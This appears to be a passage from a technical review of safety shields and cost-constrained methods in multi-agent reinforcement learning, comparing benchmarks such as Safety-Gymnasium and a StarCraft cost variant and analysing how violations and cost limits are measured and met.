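A robot that cannot communicate needs a shield that works from that robot's own observations. If the shield has to be safe against anything the other robot might do, it can block useful actions. For example, when the robots are in cells 2 and 4, Blue cannot enter cell 3 because Orange might, and Orange cannot enter because Blue might. Neither robot ever reaches cell 3, although either could enter safely if the other waited.

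Brorholt and colleagues solve this with guarantees that the designer fixes in advance. Their main example is a platoon of ten cars, nine of them controlled by agents. Every gap has to stay between 0 and 200 metres. A car can avoid hitting the one in front, but it cannot stop the one behind from hitting it. Its shield is therefore designed on the assumption that the car behind will keep its distance, and the shield of the car behind enforces this.

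The promises have an order, and each agent may rely only on agents earlier in that order. This prevents circular arguments in which two agents each rely on the other for safety. The resulting theorem guarantees safety for the whole team without communication. The theorem requires a finite model that includes every possible transition, a suitable set of promises, and local shields that can enforce them. Brorholt and colleagues wrote the promises by hand.

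An unshielded platoon trained with MAPPO and a penalty for unsafe steps still had a significant number of violations. The task's objective was to keep the cars close together. The best MAPPO policy did this better than the shielded policy, but it did so by risking a crash.

*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) removes the need for an order. Its algorithm checks a complete set of promises, called a contract, at once. It searches for a region of states in which every combination of actions that the local shields permit keeps all the promises. In the corridor, one contract could make Orange wait while Blue enters cell 3, and another could do the reverse. During training, the team tries different certified contracts and favours those that earn more reward.

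The guarantee assumes that the finite model preserves everything relevant to the rule and that each agent can work out its permitted actions from its own observations. The team may switch contracts only between episodes.

Contracts made a practical difference in three of the six test environments, where ordinary local shields could not enforce the chosen rule. In one of them, two robots hold doors open by standing on pressure plates while a third runs through. The rule requires the runner always to have a way back. Without guarantees from the door holders, the baseline shield kept the runner away from the doors.

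The guarantees in this study are also narrow, because a proof that the team follows a rule does not cover any other kind of accident. In the warehouse environment, the rule forbids an empty robot from blocking one that is carrying a requested shelf. In the foraging environment, it forbids failed attempts to pick up food.

The table compares the violations and computing times.

| Shield | Test environments | Violations with the shield on | Time to compute the shield |
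|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised | Four grid maps, two agents | None in evaluation | Under two minutes |
| Factored | The same maps, plus two navigation tasks with four agents | None in evaluation on the maps, none in training on the navigation tasks | Under two minutes |
| Dynamic, known model | Grid maps with four agents, two navigation tasks with 4 to 12 | None in training on the maps, none in testing on the navigation tasks | Not reported |
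| Dynamic, learned model | Two navigation tasks, four and eight agents | Collisions in up to 10% of test steps | Not reported |
| Compositional | Ten-car platoon, chemical plant with ten units | None in evaluation, no count for training | 6.5 seconds for the platoon, under one second for the plant |
| Contract-based | Six environments, two or three agents | No counts in the published tables | Not reported; training took 0.5 to 1.04 hours |

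Local shields take much less time to compute than a centralised shield because they don't require a model of the whole team. For a platoon of three cars and a maximum gap of 50 metres, Brorholt and colleagues needed 78 minutes to compute a centralised shield and three seconds for local ones. With the full range of 200 metres, they stopped the centralised computation after 12 hours, when it was less than 3% complete.

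Using contracts requires a search through candidate contracts before training. Adalat and colleagues considered up to 12,001 candidates in the largest cases, and their training times do not include this search.

### Exact, high-confidence and risk-limited guarantees

An exact guarantee requires the model to include every transition that can happen, but not the transitions' probabilities. Suppose a robot that tries to stay in its cell sometimes slips into the next one. If the corridor model includes this possibility, the shield never lets the robots stand side by side, however rare a slip is. If the model leaves it out, the proof still holds for the model, but the real robots can collide.

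An exact shield's guarantee comes from the proof, so zero collisions in an experiment mainly confirm that the model and the code are correct. Experiments matter more when the algorithm has to learn the model, because the learned model's predictions may be wrong.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a set of possible transition probabilities when the model is learned. For example, if the data support, with 99% confidence, a slip probability between 0.5% and 2%, the shield has to meet the safety requirement for the worst value in that range. More data narrow the range, so the shield can permit more actions. The resulting guarantee holds with a high, specified level of confidence. Xiao and colleagues also describe their learned shield as safe with high probability, but they give no bound on that probability and do not analyze errors in the learned model.

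A probabilistic shield allows some risk even when its model is perfect. This is useful when every action carries a tiny risk, because an exact shield would block them all. The designer chooses how much risk is acceptable, but a limit on the risk of each action is not a limit on the risk of the whole episode.

### Why violations remained on the slippery cliff

Pranger and Könighofer tested risk limits in a grid world where an agent has to reach a goal without slipping into lava. On slippery tiles, it has a 10% chance of sliding north or south, depending on the tilt. For each action *a* in state *s*, their shield calculates

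risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × (lowest achievable chance of ever reaching lava from s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The shield permits actions whose risk is at or below a threshold. Pranger and Könighofer trained agents with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, with five runs for each.

Both shields prevented most of the accidents, and the agents earned high rewards early in training. An inaccurate model is unlikely to explain the few violations that remained, because the software generates the shield's model directly from the environment.

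The threshold allows some violations, and the agent's total risk can exceed it. The risk formula assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible after the current action, but at the next step it may take another permitted risk. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, give an example in which the agent twice chooses between a safe action and one with a 10% chance of failure. After both choices, it faces another 10% chance of failure that it cannot avoid. If it takes only one risky action, its total risk is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, so a shield with a threshold of 0.2 permits either risky action. But an agent that takes both fails with probability 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271.

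The excess can be much larger over a long episode. Suppose an agent walks along the edge of the lava with a 1% chance of falling in at each step, and could retreat to complete safety at any time. Every step meets a threshold of 0.01, but the chance of falling in over 100 steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With a risk of 0.001 per step, the chance over 100 steps is still about 10%.

If the shield permits no action, it falls back on the actions with the lowest risk, even if that risk is above the threshold. Pranger and Könighofer do not report how many violations came from this fallback and how many from permitted risks.

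Risk also accumulates over training. Even if a shield kept the risk of a violation at 0.001 per episode, we would expect about ten violations in 10,000 episodes. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) addresses this by setting a safety budget of 10⁻³ for an entire training run in a fixed environment. In its experiments with changing environments, the budget is 10⁻⁷ per episode, which would add up to at most 10⁻³ over 10,000 episodes.

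With a threshold of zero, risks cannot accumulate. Pranger and Könighofer used this setting in a second environment, where the agent had to avoid a patrolling opponent. The shield assumed that the opponent would always make the worst possible move for the agent. The shielded agent learned to reach the goal while consistently avoiding capture, whereas the opponent kept catching the unshielded one. The exact guarantee holds only if the agent starts in a state from which it can avoid capture with certainty.

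Heck and colleagues prove that, in general, no shield can both limit the total risk and allow every policy that meets the limit. Suppose a coin toss sends an agent into room A or room B, and each room has one safe action and one that always causes an accident. The total risk must be at most 50%. A policy that takes the dangerous action in only one of the rooms meets the limit, but a policy that takes it in both has an accident every time. When the agent is in room A, the shield has no information about what it would have done in room B, so the shield has to rule out one of the acceptable policies.

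Heck and colleagues therefore build shields that at first permit only the safest actions. The shields gradually permit other actions that agents have tried to use, but only if the worst permitted policy still meets the total risk limit. In their experiments, the shields were guaranteed safe and much less restrictive than the other safe options, but they may need large records of past behaviour.

### A cost budget is a different requirement

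When the cost limit is above zero, "never enter an unsafe state" is a stricter requirement than "keep total cost within the limit". An Ant that exceeds the speed threshold for 20 steps has entered an unsafe state but is still within a cost limit of 25. A standard shield with the rule "never exceed the threshold" would keep the cost at zero, but it would also forbid the 25 speeding steps that the limit allows.

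A shield can enforce the budget if its state includes the cost already incurred. For the Ant, this is a counter that starts at 0 and rises by 1 with every speeding step. The rule becomes that the counter never exceeds 25, which is an ordinary state-safety rule for the enlarged model. Sauté RL tracks the budget similarly, but it changes the reward instead of blocking actions.

The shield would have to intervene before the budget runs out. Suppose a fast Ant needs six more speeding steps to slow below the threshold. It has to start braking by the time its cost counter reaches 19, because the six steps will bring the count to 25. If the shield waited until 24, the final cost would be 30.

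This is an almost-sure limit, so it is stricter than a limit on expected cost. The earlier Ant had a mean cost of 24. If a shield capped its ten bad episodes at 25 and left the other 90 at 10, the mean would fall to 11.5, and more than half of the allowance for expected cost would go unused.

When agents share a budget, two of them may choose actions that each fit within the remaining budget but together exceed it. The shield therefore has to check the actions together or divide the remaining budget among the agents beforehand. None of the four multi-agent studies tested a cumulative budget.

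Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, tested a simpler budget rule with a single agent. At step t, the shield spreads the remaining budget evenly over the remaining steps:

threshold = (B − cost so far) / (T − t + ε),

where B is the budget, T is the episode length and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. The shield lowers this threshold further in dense or changing traffic. If the proposed action costs more than the threshold, the shield replaces it with a safer one.

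This works best for costs that can be small at each step. The Ant has a budget of 25 over 1,000 steps, so the threshold starts at 0.025 and the shield blocks speeding, which costs 1 per step. If the Ant incurs no cost, the threshold does not reach 1 until about the last 25 steps, so the entire budget would go unused until then.

Tomashevskiy proves that total cost stays within the budget if the thresholds add up to no more than the budget. They often add up to more. In the Ant example, they would total about 187 if the robot never sped. The budget still holds because the threshold is never larger than the remaining budget, so no permitted step can exceed it. This guarantee depends on there always being an action below the threshold, and an Ant that needs six steps to slow down may not have one.

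The experiments used four simulated driving tasks, where the cost measured how close the car came to other vehicles. Adding the shield to a trained policy reduced the average collision rate from 8.2% to 0.7%. The remaining collisions are consistent with the theorem, which covers proximity cost and assumes that a suitable replacement action exists.

Other budget-based shields give weaker guarantees by design. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the remaining budget with a learned prediction of future cost. Its default version makes actions that would exceed the budget less likely but does not forbid them. *ProSh* (2025) also adds a budget to the state, but its theorem concerns expected discounted cost, so individual episodes can exceed the limit. Its bound also relies on a learned estimate of the lowest achievable cost.

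### Measuring a shielded policy

The number of violations with the shield active measures how safe the complete system is. Researchers should count violations during training as well as evaluation, because safe exploration is one of the main reasons to use a shield. The intervention rate is the share of steps in which the shield changes or restricts the agents' choices. A low rate may mean the policy has learned to act safely, while a high rate means much of the behaviour comes from the shield.

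The reward lost to shielding is the difference in reward between the shielded policy and a comparable unshielded one. Running the trained policy with the shield switched off shows how much of its safety depends on the shield. This matters if the shield might fail or someone might deploy the policy without it.

| Study | Violations with the shield on | Intervention rate | Reward compared with no shield | Violations by the same policy without the shield |
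|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElSayed-Aly and colleagues | Training and evaluation | No | Yes | No |
| Xiao and colleagues | Training and testing | No | Yes | No |
| Brorholt and colleagues | Evaluation | No | Yes, against MAPPO | No |
| Adalat and colleagues | Listed among the extended results, but not in the tables | Listed among the extended results, but not in the tables | Yes | No |
| Pranger and Könighofer | Training | No | Yes | No |
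| Tomashevskiy | Evaluation | Part of a theoretical bound | Theoretical bound | Yes, for a policy trained without the shield |

Most of the reward comparisons use separately trained policies, so they combine two effects of the shield. It blocks some high-reward actions, but it also changes what the agents learn, which can increase reward, as it did on several of ElSayed-Aly and colleagues' maps. Brorholt and colleagues' comparison with MAPPO cannot isolate the shield's effect because the learning algorithm also differs.

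Under Tomashevskiy's bound, the discounted reward loss is at most ηΔ/(1 − γ) if the shield intervenes with probability at most η at each step and each intervention changes the immediate reward by at most Δ. With η = 0.01, Δ = 1 and γ = 0.99, the loss is at most 1 point. The bound assumes that interventions don't affect later rewards. This is a strong assumption, since a car that brakes once may miss a gap in traffic and arrive much later.

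The largest omission is in the last column of the table, because none of the four multi-agent studies reports whether its agents learned to avoid the forbidden actions. An agent trained with a pre-shield never tries those actions, so it gets no evidence that they are dangerous and may choose them often without the shield. A post-shield that penalizes each correction, like the one ElSayed-Aly and colleagues use, at least gives the agent a reason to avoid them.

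Tomashevskiy ran the same policy with and without the shield, but that policy was trained without one, so the comparison shows how much safety the shield adds but not whether training with a shield makes a policy depend on it. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) compares agents trained with a shield to agents given the same shield only after training. Both groups had zero collisions and performed well on the task, but both had the shield on during the test, so the results don't show how the agents trained with a shield would behave without it.

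## How do cooperative benchmarks define and record cost?

Each benchmark defines what incurs a cost and which agents are assigned it. Researchers then choose a limit and a way of averaging. In the main cooperative suites, an unsafe step usually has a cost of 1, however unsafe it is. The most common published figure is this cost averaged over agents, summed over an episode, and then averaged over episodes and runs. Methods are easy to compare on this figure if the task and limit are the same, but it gives little information about individual agents or episodes. Two papers that use the same task may also record its cost differently.

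### Walls, bombs and pegs

Gu and colleagues built two suites to test MACPO. The first, Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo, takes jointly controlled robots from an earlier benchmark, keeps their physics and rewards, and adds obstacles. The Ant moves through a corridor 10 metres wide and incurs a cost when it comes within 1.8 metres of a wall, which leaves a cost-free strip 6.4 metres wide down the middle. It also incurs a cost for toppling, defined as a torso height below 0.2 or above 1.0 metres.

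The project page for a later version of this work, *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Robot Control*, describes more of the tasks. The HalfCheetah runs in a corridor with moving bombs and incurs a cost of 1 at every step it is within 9 metres of one. The corridor walls restrict its movement but incur no cost. The linked Ants have the same cost rule as the single Ant, in corridors 9 or 12 metres wide. The project page and the original paper differ on some details. For example, the paper describes walls that fold at 30 degrees in the Ant task, while the project page describes them in a linked-Ant task.

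The second suite, Safe Multi-Agent Robosuite, contains the peg-in-hole task for two robot arms. The team incurs a cost of 1 if the peg touches marked areas, or gets too close to them while it is in the wrong place or at the wrong angle.

Gu and colleagues' formal model gives each agent its own costs and limits, but this makes little difference for the Ant because the published cost rule depends only on the torso, which all the agents share.

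The original limits were very tight, at 0.2 for the Ant and 5 for the HalfCheetah. In episodes of 1,000 steps, a limit of 0.2 allows an average of one unsafe step every five episodes, and a limit of 5 allows an average of five per episode. In a training batch of 16 full-length episodes, an Ant team would exceed its limit on the fourth unsafe step.

The suite does not define these limits. Its project page lists no limits or episode lengths, and Zhao and colleagues later used a limit of 50 for the Ant, 250 times the original. A claim that a method "met the limit on Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo" therefore means little without the limit used.

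### Robot hands

Two further sets of tasks use Isaac Gym, a simulator that runs many environments in parallel on a graphics processor. In Safe Multi-Agent Isaac Gym, from the same project as the corridor tasks, one robot hand passes an object to another while one of its fingers must stay within a restricted range of motion. The project page does not include the range or the cost limit.

Ji and colleagues give exact ranges for a similar set of tasks in Safety-Gymnasium, where one hand throws a ball to the other. Under the *Safety Joint* rule, the cost is 1 whenever one joint of the forefinger leaves the range from −10 to 10 degrees, half of its full range. *Safety Finger* restricts three joints of the forefinger, each to the middle half of its range, and the cost is 1 whether one joint or all three are out of range. The formulas have no agent index, so they do not specify whether the agents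 controlling the other hand share the cost.

According to the Safety-Gymnasium documentation, the restriction exists because a policy that works well in simulation can still cause significant damage through excessive control when used on a real hand.

### Speed limits

Recent papers on constrained teams that use the Ant, this report's running example, most often use the velocity tasks in Safety-Gymnasium. A name such as "2×4 Ant" means two agents with four joints each. Shmueli and Shperberg list the speed thresholds for three of these tasks: 2.522 metres per second for the 2×4 Ant, 2.418 for the 4×2 Ant and 3.227 for the 2×3 HalfCheetah.

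The first two thresholds apply to the same robot, the Ant. If it runs at a steady 2.45 metres per second, it never breaks the rule when two agents control it but breaks it at every step when four do. Costs from the two tasks therefore measure different physical behaviour, and a lower cost with four agents than with two would not show that the robot ran more slowly.

The documentation's note on the multi-agent thresholds does not describe the experiments behind them. If the designers followed their single-agent rule of setting the threshold at half the top speed, the two Ant thresholds differ because the two teams reached different top speeds. Researchers who divide a robot differently from the eight published splits have to choose their own threshold.

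Ji and colleagues' paper confusingly describes the cost as the Euclidean norm of the robot's velocities in two directions. Read literally, this would give even a slow robot a cost at every step, and a fast one a cost of several points per step. The published results instead fit the binary cost in the documentation. The highest multi-agent cost they report is 39.23 times the limit of 25, or about 981, just below the 1,000 that a robot would incur by speeding at every step. The norm is probably the speed that the environment compares with the threshold.

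SafePO, the algorithm library released with Safety-Gymnasium, uses a default cost limit of 25. This allows an Ant to speed for 2.5% of a 1,000-step episode, or 1.25 of its 50 seconds. The limit is 125 times the original 0.2 on the corridor Ant, but the difficulty of meeting the two limits doesn't scale with their size because the tasks penalize different behavior. An Ant can run at full speed down the middle of a corridor without incurring cost, whereas a speed limit directly opposes the reward for running. In Ji and colleagues' tests on the speed-limited Ants, the constrained methods earned 50% to 57% of the reward of MAPPO, which ignores cost. On the harder corridor Ant tasks, Gu and colleagues' MAPPO-Lagrangian earned more reward than MAPPO.

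Shmueli and Shperberg also ran the speed tasks with limits of 0.2, 1 and 5, close to those that Gu and colleagues had used for obstacles. A limit of 0.2 is much harder to meet for speeding than in the corridor, because the robot has to run as close to the speed threshold as it can while crossing it only once in 5,000 steps.

### Several robots in one space

In the velocity tasks, all the agents share one body. Safety-Gymnasium also has MultiGoal tasks, in which separate robots navigate the same space. *Co2PO* describes the costs in MultiGoal tasks as arising from unsafe states or contacts, such as entering a hazard. One robot can behave safely while another does not, so in these tasks it matters how the agents' costs are combined.

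*Co2PO* includes three levels of this task with Ant robots. At level 0, all five methods had a cost of exactly zero throughout, including the two that ignore cost. Such a task can test navigation but not whether a method obeys a cost limit, and counting it as a success would make every method look more compliant.

### Adding a cost to StarCraft

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a standard test of cooperation, has a reward for winning battles but no cost, so Shmueli and Shperberg added costs for lost units and for survivors when enemies remain. Each lost unit, including one that sacrifices itself, adds to every agent's cost. The cost for survivors does not apply if a unit died on the last step.

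If surviving units added no cost when time ran out, a team could meet any limit by running away. Because they are counted, a defeat on the map 8m almost always has a cost of 8, whether the enemy destroys the team or time runs out. The cost of a victory is only the number of units lost.

The average cost therefore combines casualties with the share of battles lost. CA-MAMBA won 95% of its battles on 8m at a mean cost of 2.05. Defeats accounted for about 0.4 of that cost, and the rest came from victories, at about 1.7 lost units each.

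The speed cost starts near zero and rises as the Ant robot learns to run. The StarCraft cost does almost the opposite. A new team loses every battle and starts at the maximum cost, which falls as the team learns to fight. Low cost early in training therefore requires skill in StarCraft but not on the Ant.

Shmueli and Shperberg tested 12 maps, each with a limit of 0 and a looser limit of 1 or 4. The looser limits vary in strictness. A limit of 4 allows the team to lose 80% of its five units on 2s3z, but only 40% of its ten units on MMM.

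The researchers also tried a second cost, which adds 1 for every pair of moving allied units that are too close together. The highest possible cost per step grows much faster than team size, from 1 with two units to 28 with eight. The researchers added both costs themselves, so results for them are not comparable with those in other StarCraft papers, even on the same map.

### From one step to a published number

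*Co2PO* describes how SafePO calculates an episode's cost. With n agents and T steps, it is

C = Σₜ (1/n) Σᵢ cₜⁱ,

where cₜⁱ is agent i's cost at step t, and the sums run over all T steps and all n agents. A speeding step of the two-agent Ant contributes 1, because both agents pay, whereas a step in which one of two separate robots enters a hazard contributes only 1/2.

Researchers can measure cost in training episodes or in separate evaluation episodes. Agents play training episodes to collect data, usually drawing each action at random from the policy's probabilities. SafePO's training loop pauses periodically to test the current policy in evaluation episodes. *Co2PO* reports costs from these evaluations, with deterministic actions, meaning the policy always chooses the same action for the same input. It uses three runs per method but does not state how many episodes each evaluation contains.

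Shmueli and Shperberg use the training episodes instead, even for the MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian baselines that they ran with SafePO's code. For CA-MAMBA, the window of 5,000 interactions before each checkpoint covers about five episodes of HalfCheetah but roughly 150 of the shorter battles on 8m. CA-MAMBA updates its policy after every episode, so the average over this window covers a series of slightly different policies.

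The StarCraft baselines log their costs once per batch of data, so their averages cover 10,000 to 50,000 interactions. The logs also contain a small error, since MAPPO-Lagrangian has a recorded cost of up to 10.11 on MMM, where the team has only ten units to lose. Shmueli and Shperberg point this out and report the numbers unchanged. An error of about 1% hardly matters when a team loses every unit, but it could change whether a team with a cost near its limit is recorded as meeting it.

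Ji and colleagues compare SafePO with other libraries in a table of single-agent results, using "10 evaluation iterations" and three random seeds. They do not specify there whether an iteration is one episode or several. The caption of their multi-agent table gives neither the number of iterations nor the number of seeds. That table has seven robot splits, although the text refers to eight multi-agent velocity tasks.

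### The practices side by side

| Study and tasks | Cost figure | Combining agents | Limit | Episodes per measurement | Runs | Violation rate reported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues, obstacles | Cost curves over training | Separate cost and limit for each agent | 0.2 to 5 | About 16 per training batch | 5 | Not in the main results |
| Ji and colleagues, speed limits | Episode cost divided by the limit | Mean | 25 | 10 "iterations" in the single-agent comparison | 3 in the single-agent comparison | No, but a chart groups costs into bands |
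| *Co2PO*, speed limits and MultiGoal | Final and peak mean cost in evaluation | Mean | 25 | Not stated | 3 | Yes |
| Shmueli and Shperberg, speed limits | Mean cost of late training episodes | Mean | 25, also 0.2, 1 and 5 | About 5 | 3, with one exception | No, but some tables count runs within the limit |
| Shmueli and Shperberg, StarCraft | Mean cost of late training episodes | Mean | 0, 1 or 4 | About 150 on 8m | 3, with a few exceptions | No |

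The chart in Ji and colleagues' paper sorts costs recorded during training into bands from "Strongly Safe" to "Strongly Unsafe". The bands show more than a mean does, but the chart pools all the velocity tasks, so a reader cannot find the violation rate for the Ant.

Of these studies, only *Co2PO* reports a violation rate for each task, which it defines as the share of evaluation episodes whose cost exceeds 25. The published values do not fit this definition well. On MultiGoal levels 1 and 2, all five methods have a rate of exactly 1.00 in every run, which would mean that no evaluation episode had a cost of 25 or less, even for a method whose final mean cost was 47. On the six-agent HalfCheetah, MACPO has a violation rate of only 1%, although its final mean cost was 25.3, just over the limit. Both results would make more sense if the rate were the share of *checkpoints* throughout training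 at which the mean cost exceeded 25. If so, the rate is not the probability that the trained team exceeds its limit in an episode.

### What the convention makes easy, and what it hides

SafePO's convention makes it simple to rank methods on one task because everyone uses the same code, threshold and default limit, and each method gets one cost. Ji and colleagues simplify this further by dividing the cost by the limit. For example, a value of 1.28 for MACPO on the 2×3 HalfCheetah means a cost of 32 speeding steps, 28% over the limit of 25. This scaling cannot work for a limit of zero, and it loses some precision. A reported 0.00 can stand for any mean cost below 0.125, which matters for a limit of 0.2 on the corridor Ant but not for a limit of 25.

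A count of unsafe steps does not measure their severity. An Ant just above its speed threshold incurs the same cost as one at twice that speed, and a HalfCheetah 8.9 metres from a bomb incurs the same cost as one right beside it. A method could halve the number of unsafe steps while making the remaining ones much more dangerous, and its cost would still fall.

The sum also depends on how long the episode lasts. An Ant that speeds for 25 steps and then falls over has a cost of 25, so it looks as compliant as one that runs for 1,000 steps and speeds in 2.5% of them. Reporting the average episode length or the cost per step would distinguish the two. HalfCheetah avoids this problem because its episodes run to full length.

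The number after the ± sign in these studies usually describes the variation between runs, after each run's episodes have been averaged, but readers can also mistake it for the variation between episodes. Three runs with mean costs of 19, 20 and 21 have a standard deviation of 1, whether every episode cost about 20 or one in ten cost 200. Ji and colleagues list cost variance among the quantities that SafePO logs, so the training records may already contain some information about the spread, but their multi-agent table omits it.

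Choosing which checkpoint to report can hide even more of the cost. *Co2PO* ranks methods by "feasible return", the highest evaluation reward at any checkpoint whose mean cost was within the limit. On the velocity tasks, MAPPO, which ignores cost, has a feasible return of 866, compared with 738 for MACPO, which is designed to obey the limit. But MAPPO's final policies had a mean cost of 525, 21 times the limit. Its feasible return comes from earlier checkpoints, probably from before the robots had learned to run fast. Feasible return is a reasonable measure if researchers save and deploy that checkpoint, but they would need to test it again on new episodes. It may have met the limit the first time because its evaluation episodes happened to have low costs.

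## Do trained policies end up within their limits?

On speed-limited robots with a cost limit of 25, teams trained with constrained methods usually keep their average cost within the limit. They exceed the limit more often when it is close to zero, when the cost counts StarCraft casualties, and when several robots must avoid hazards in the same space.

### Ten million interactions on speed-limited robots

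In 2026, Shmueli and Shperberg retrained MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian with SafePO's code for ten million interactions per run. They used the default cost limit of 25 and then a much tighter limit for each robot. The table shows mean episode cost and reward at the end of training, averaged over three runs, except for MACPO on the HalfCheetah at limit 25, which had two.

| Task | Limit | MACPO cost | MACPO reward | MAPPO-Lagrangian cost | MAPPO-Lagrangian reward |
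|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, two agents | 25 | 10.5 | 798 | 1.4 | 1,580 |
| Ant, four agents | 25 | 23.6 | 1,287 | 0.1 | 1,866 |
| HalfCheetah, two agents | 25 | 22.0 | 1,374 | 0.0 | 1,141 |
| Ant, two agents | 0.2 | 1.21 | 859 | 0.13 | 1,549 |
| Ant, four agents | 1 | 3.36 | 1,098 | 0.43 | 1,723 |
| HalfCheetah, two agents | 5 | 5.00 | 1,317 | 0.10 | 1,138 |

With a cost limit of 25, all six mean costs were within the limit. MACPO's mean cost was close to the limit on two tasks, and the spread between runs implies that at least one of its four-agent Ant runs exceeded 25. MAPPO-Lagrangian's mean cost was never more than 6% of the limit.

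MACPO's higher cost did not reliably come with higher reward. On both Ant tasks, MACPO violated the speed constraint more often than MAPPO-Lagrangian, yet its reward was lower. Its reward was higher only on HalfCheetah.

MAPPO-Lagrangian met all three tight limits, while MACPO met only the HalfCheetah's, with a cost of exactly 5.00. On the two-agent Ant, MACPO's cost was six times the limit, but the excess was about one speeding step per episode, or 0.05 seconds of running. MACPO's practical update leaves no margin for prediction error, so an error that small is enough to miss a limit of 0.2, though it would rarely matter at a limit of 25.

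CA-MAMBA, which had only one million interactions, also met the limit of 25 on all three tasks. Its mean cost was 0.5 on the four-agent Ant and 17.4 and 16.6 on the other two. With its standard multiplier, it exceeded all three tight limits. On the four-agent Ant with a limit of 1, its cost was 2.5, and neither a larger step size nor PID control brought the cost within the limit.

When Shmueli and Shperberg started the multiplier at 1 instead of near zero on the HalfCheetah, mean cost at limit 5 fell from 18.2 to 4.0 and reward rose from 1,974 to 2,266. At limit 25, mean cost was 19.1. One of the three runs at each limit was still over it, but the improvement supports the earlier diagnosis that the standard multiplier rises too slowly.

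### Robots that have barely learned to move

After one million interactions at limit 25, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian had even lower mean costs, between 0.0 and 0.3 on the three tasks. Their rewards were also very low, at 207 to 374 for MACPO and 439 to 791 for MAPPO-Lagrangian. Shmueli and Shperberg attribute the near-zero costs to policies that had not yet learned to move properly.

The HalfCheetah's reward gives a rough idea of its speed. In the standard version of this task, the reward at each step is the forward speed in metres per second minus a penalty of at most 0.6 for effort. MACPO's reward of 207 over 1,000 steps therefore means an average speed of between 0.2 and 0.8 metres per second. The robot incurs cost only above 3.227 metres per second, so one this slow would meet almost any cost limit, even if its training had ignored cost.

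A policy that meets a tight cost limit early in training can exceed it once the robots learn to run. MACPO met all three tight limits after one million interactions but only one after ten million. On the two-agent Ant, its reward rose from 299 to 859, and its cost rose from 0.19, just within the limit of 0.2, to 1.21.

Low cost is evidence of a learned constraint only if a team trained without the constraint would have exceeded the limit by the same point in training. *Co2PO* includes such a baseline, MAPPO trained without regard to cost. After three million interactions, MAPPO's mean cost was between 286 and 806 on four speed-limited tasks, so low costs at that stage show an effect of the constraint.

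A constrained policy can be slower than its cost limit requires. By the same reward calculation, MAPPO-Lagrangian's HalfCheetah averaged between 1.1 and 1.7 metres per second after ten million interactions, about a third to a half of the permitted speed. CA-MAMBA's HalfCheetah earned more than twice as much reward while staying within the same cost limit of 25.

### MAPPO-Lagrangian hardly responds to the limit

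MAPPO-Lagrangian's results barely changed when the cost limit changed. On the two-agent Ant, the loose limit was 125 times the tight one, but reward differed by 2%. On the HalfCheetah, the rewards under the two limits were 1,141 and 1,138. MACPO's costs, by contrast, were four to nine times as high under the loose limits as under the tight ones.

The multiplier settings may explain this result. *Co2PO* lists a starting multiplier of 0.78 and a step size of 0.00001 for SafePO's MAPPO-Lagrangian, so exceeding the cost limit by 100 changes the multiplier by only 0.001. The published pseudocode also scales down the excess and resets the multiplier at each agent's update. If Shmueli and Shperberg's runs used the same settings, the multiplier would have stayed close to 0.78 and worked much like a fixed penalty.

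On these robots, a penalty of that size happens to keep cost below every limit tested. MAPPO-Lagrangian therefore complied without adjusting its behaviour to the limit, which makes its compliance less impressive than it looks. A limit of 25 speeding steps would produce almost the same robot behaviour as a limit of 0.2.

### Casualty limits in StarCraft

The table shows how many casualty limits each method met in Shmueli and Shperberg's StarCraft experiments, which used one zero and one nonzero limit on each of 12 maps. A team meets a limit if its mean cost does not exceed it.

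| Method | Interactions | Nonzero limits met, of 12 | Zero limits met, of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CA-MAMBA | 100,000 | 5 | 0 |
| MACPO | 100,000 | 0 | 0 |
| MACPO | 5 million | 5 | 0 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 100,000 | 0 | 0 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 1 million | 5 | 0 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 5 million | 8 | 1 |

More training improved compliance here, whereas it worsened MACPO's compliance with the tight speed limits. After 100,000 interactions, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian had won no battles on 11 of the 12 maps and incurred the maximum cost on all of them. As the teams learned to win, they also lost fewer units.

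CA-MAMBA's main advantage was that it needed much less data. MAPPO-Lagrangian typically needed 10 to 20 times as many interactions to match both CA-MAMBA's cost and win rate. With 50 times as many, MAPPO-Lagrangian did better on both measures in most cases.

MAPPO-Lagrangian exceeded four of the nonzero limits after five million interactions. On three of those maps, it also won no battles. On the fourth, *bane_vs_bane*, it won every battle but lost an average of 5.2 units, above the limit of 4. Winning on this map normally involves some losses because it includes Banelings, units that blow themselves up to attack.

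The only team to meet a zero limit was MAPPO-Lagrangian's on *2m_vs_1z*, where two Marines fight one Zealot, after two million interactions. Two other teams came close but missed, since a single lost unit breaks a limit of zero. On *3m*, where three Marines fight three, MAPPO-Lagrangian had a mean cost of 0.02 after five million interactions, or about one lost Marine in 50 battles. On *8m*, the mean was 0.90.

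For MACPO, a stricter limit often led to more casualties:

| Map | MACPO cost, limit 0 | Battles won, limit 0 | Looser limit | MACPO cost, looser limit | Battles won, looser limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *3m* | 3.00 | 0% | 1 | 0.27 | 100% |
| *2s_vs_1sc* | 2.00 | 0% | 1 | 0.16 | 99% |
| *3s_vs_3z* | 3.00 | 0% | 1 | 0.82 | 82% |
| *2s3z* | 5.00 | 0% | 4 | 1.94 | 93% |

MACPO's recovery step, which ignores reward and only reduces cost, may explain this. A new team that loses all its units is much further from a limit of zero than from a limit of 4, so it is more likely to need recovery steps. Those steps ignore the reward for damaging and killing enemies, from which the team would learn to win and keep its units alive. Shmueli and Shperberg did not test this explanation. None of the runs in this table stopped before five million interactions, though some of their other MACPO runs did.

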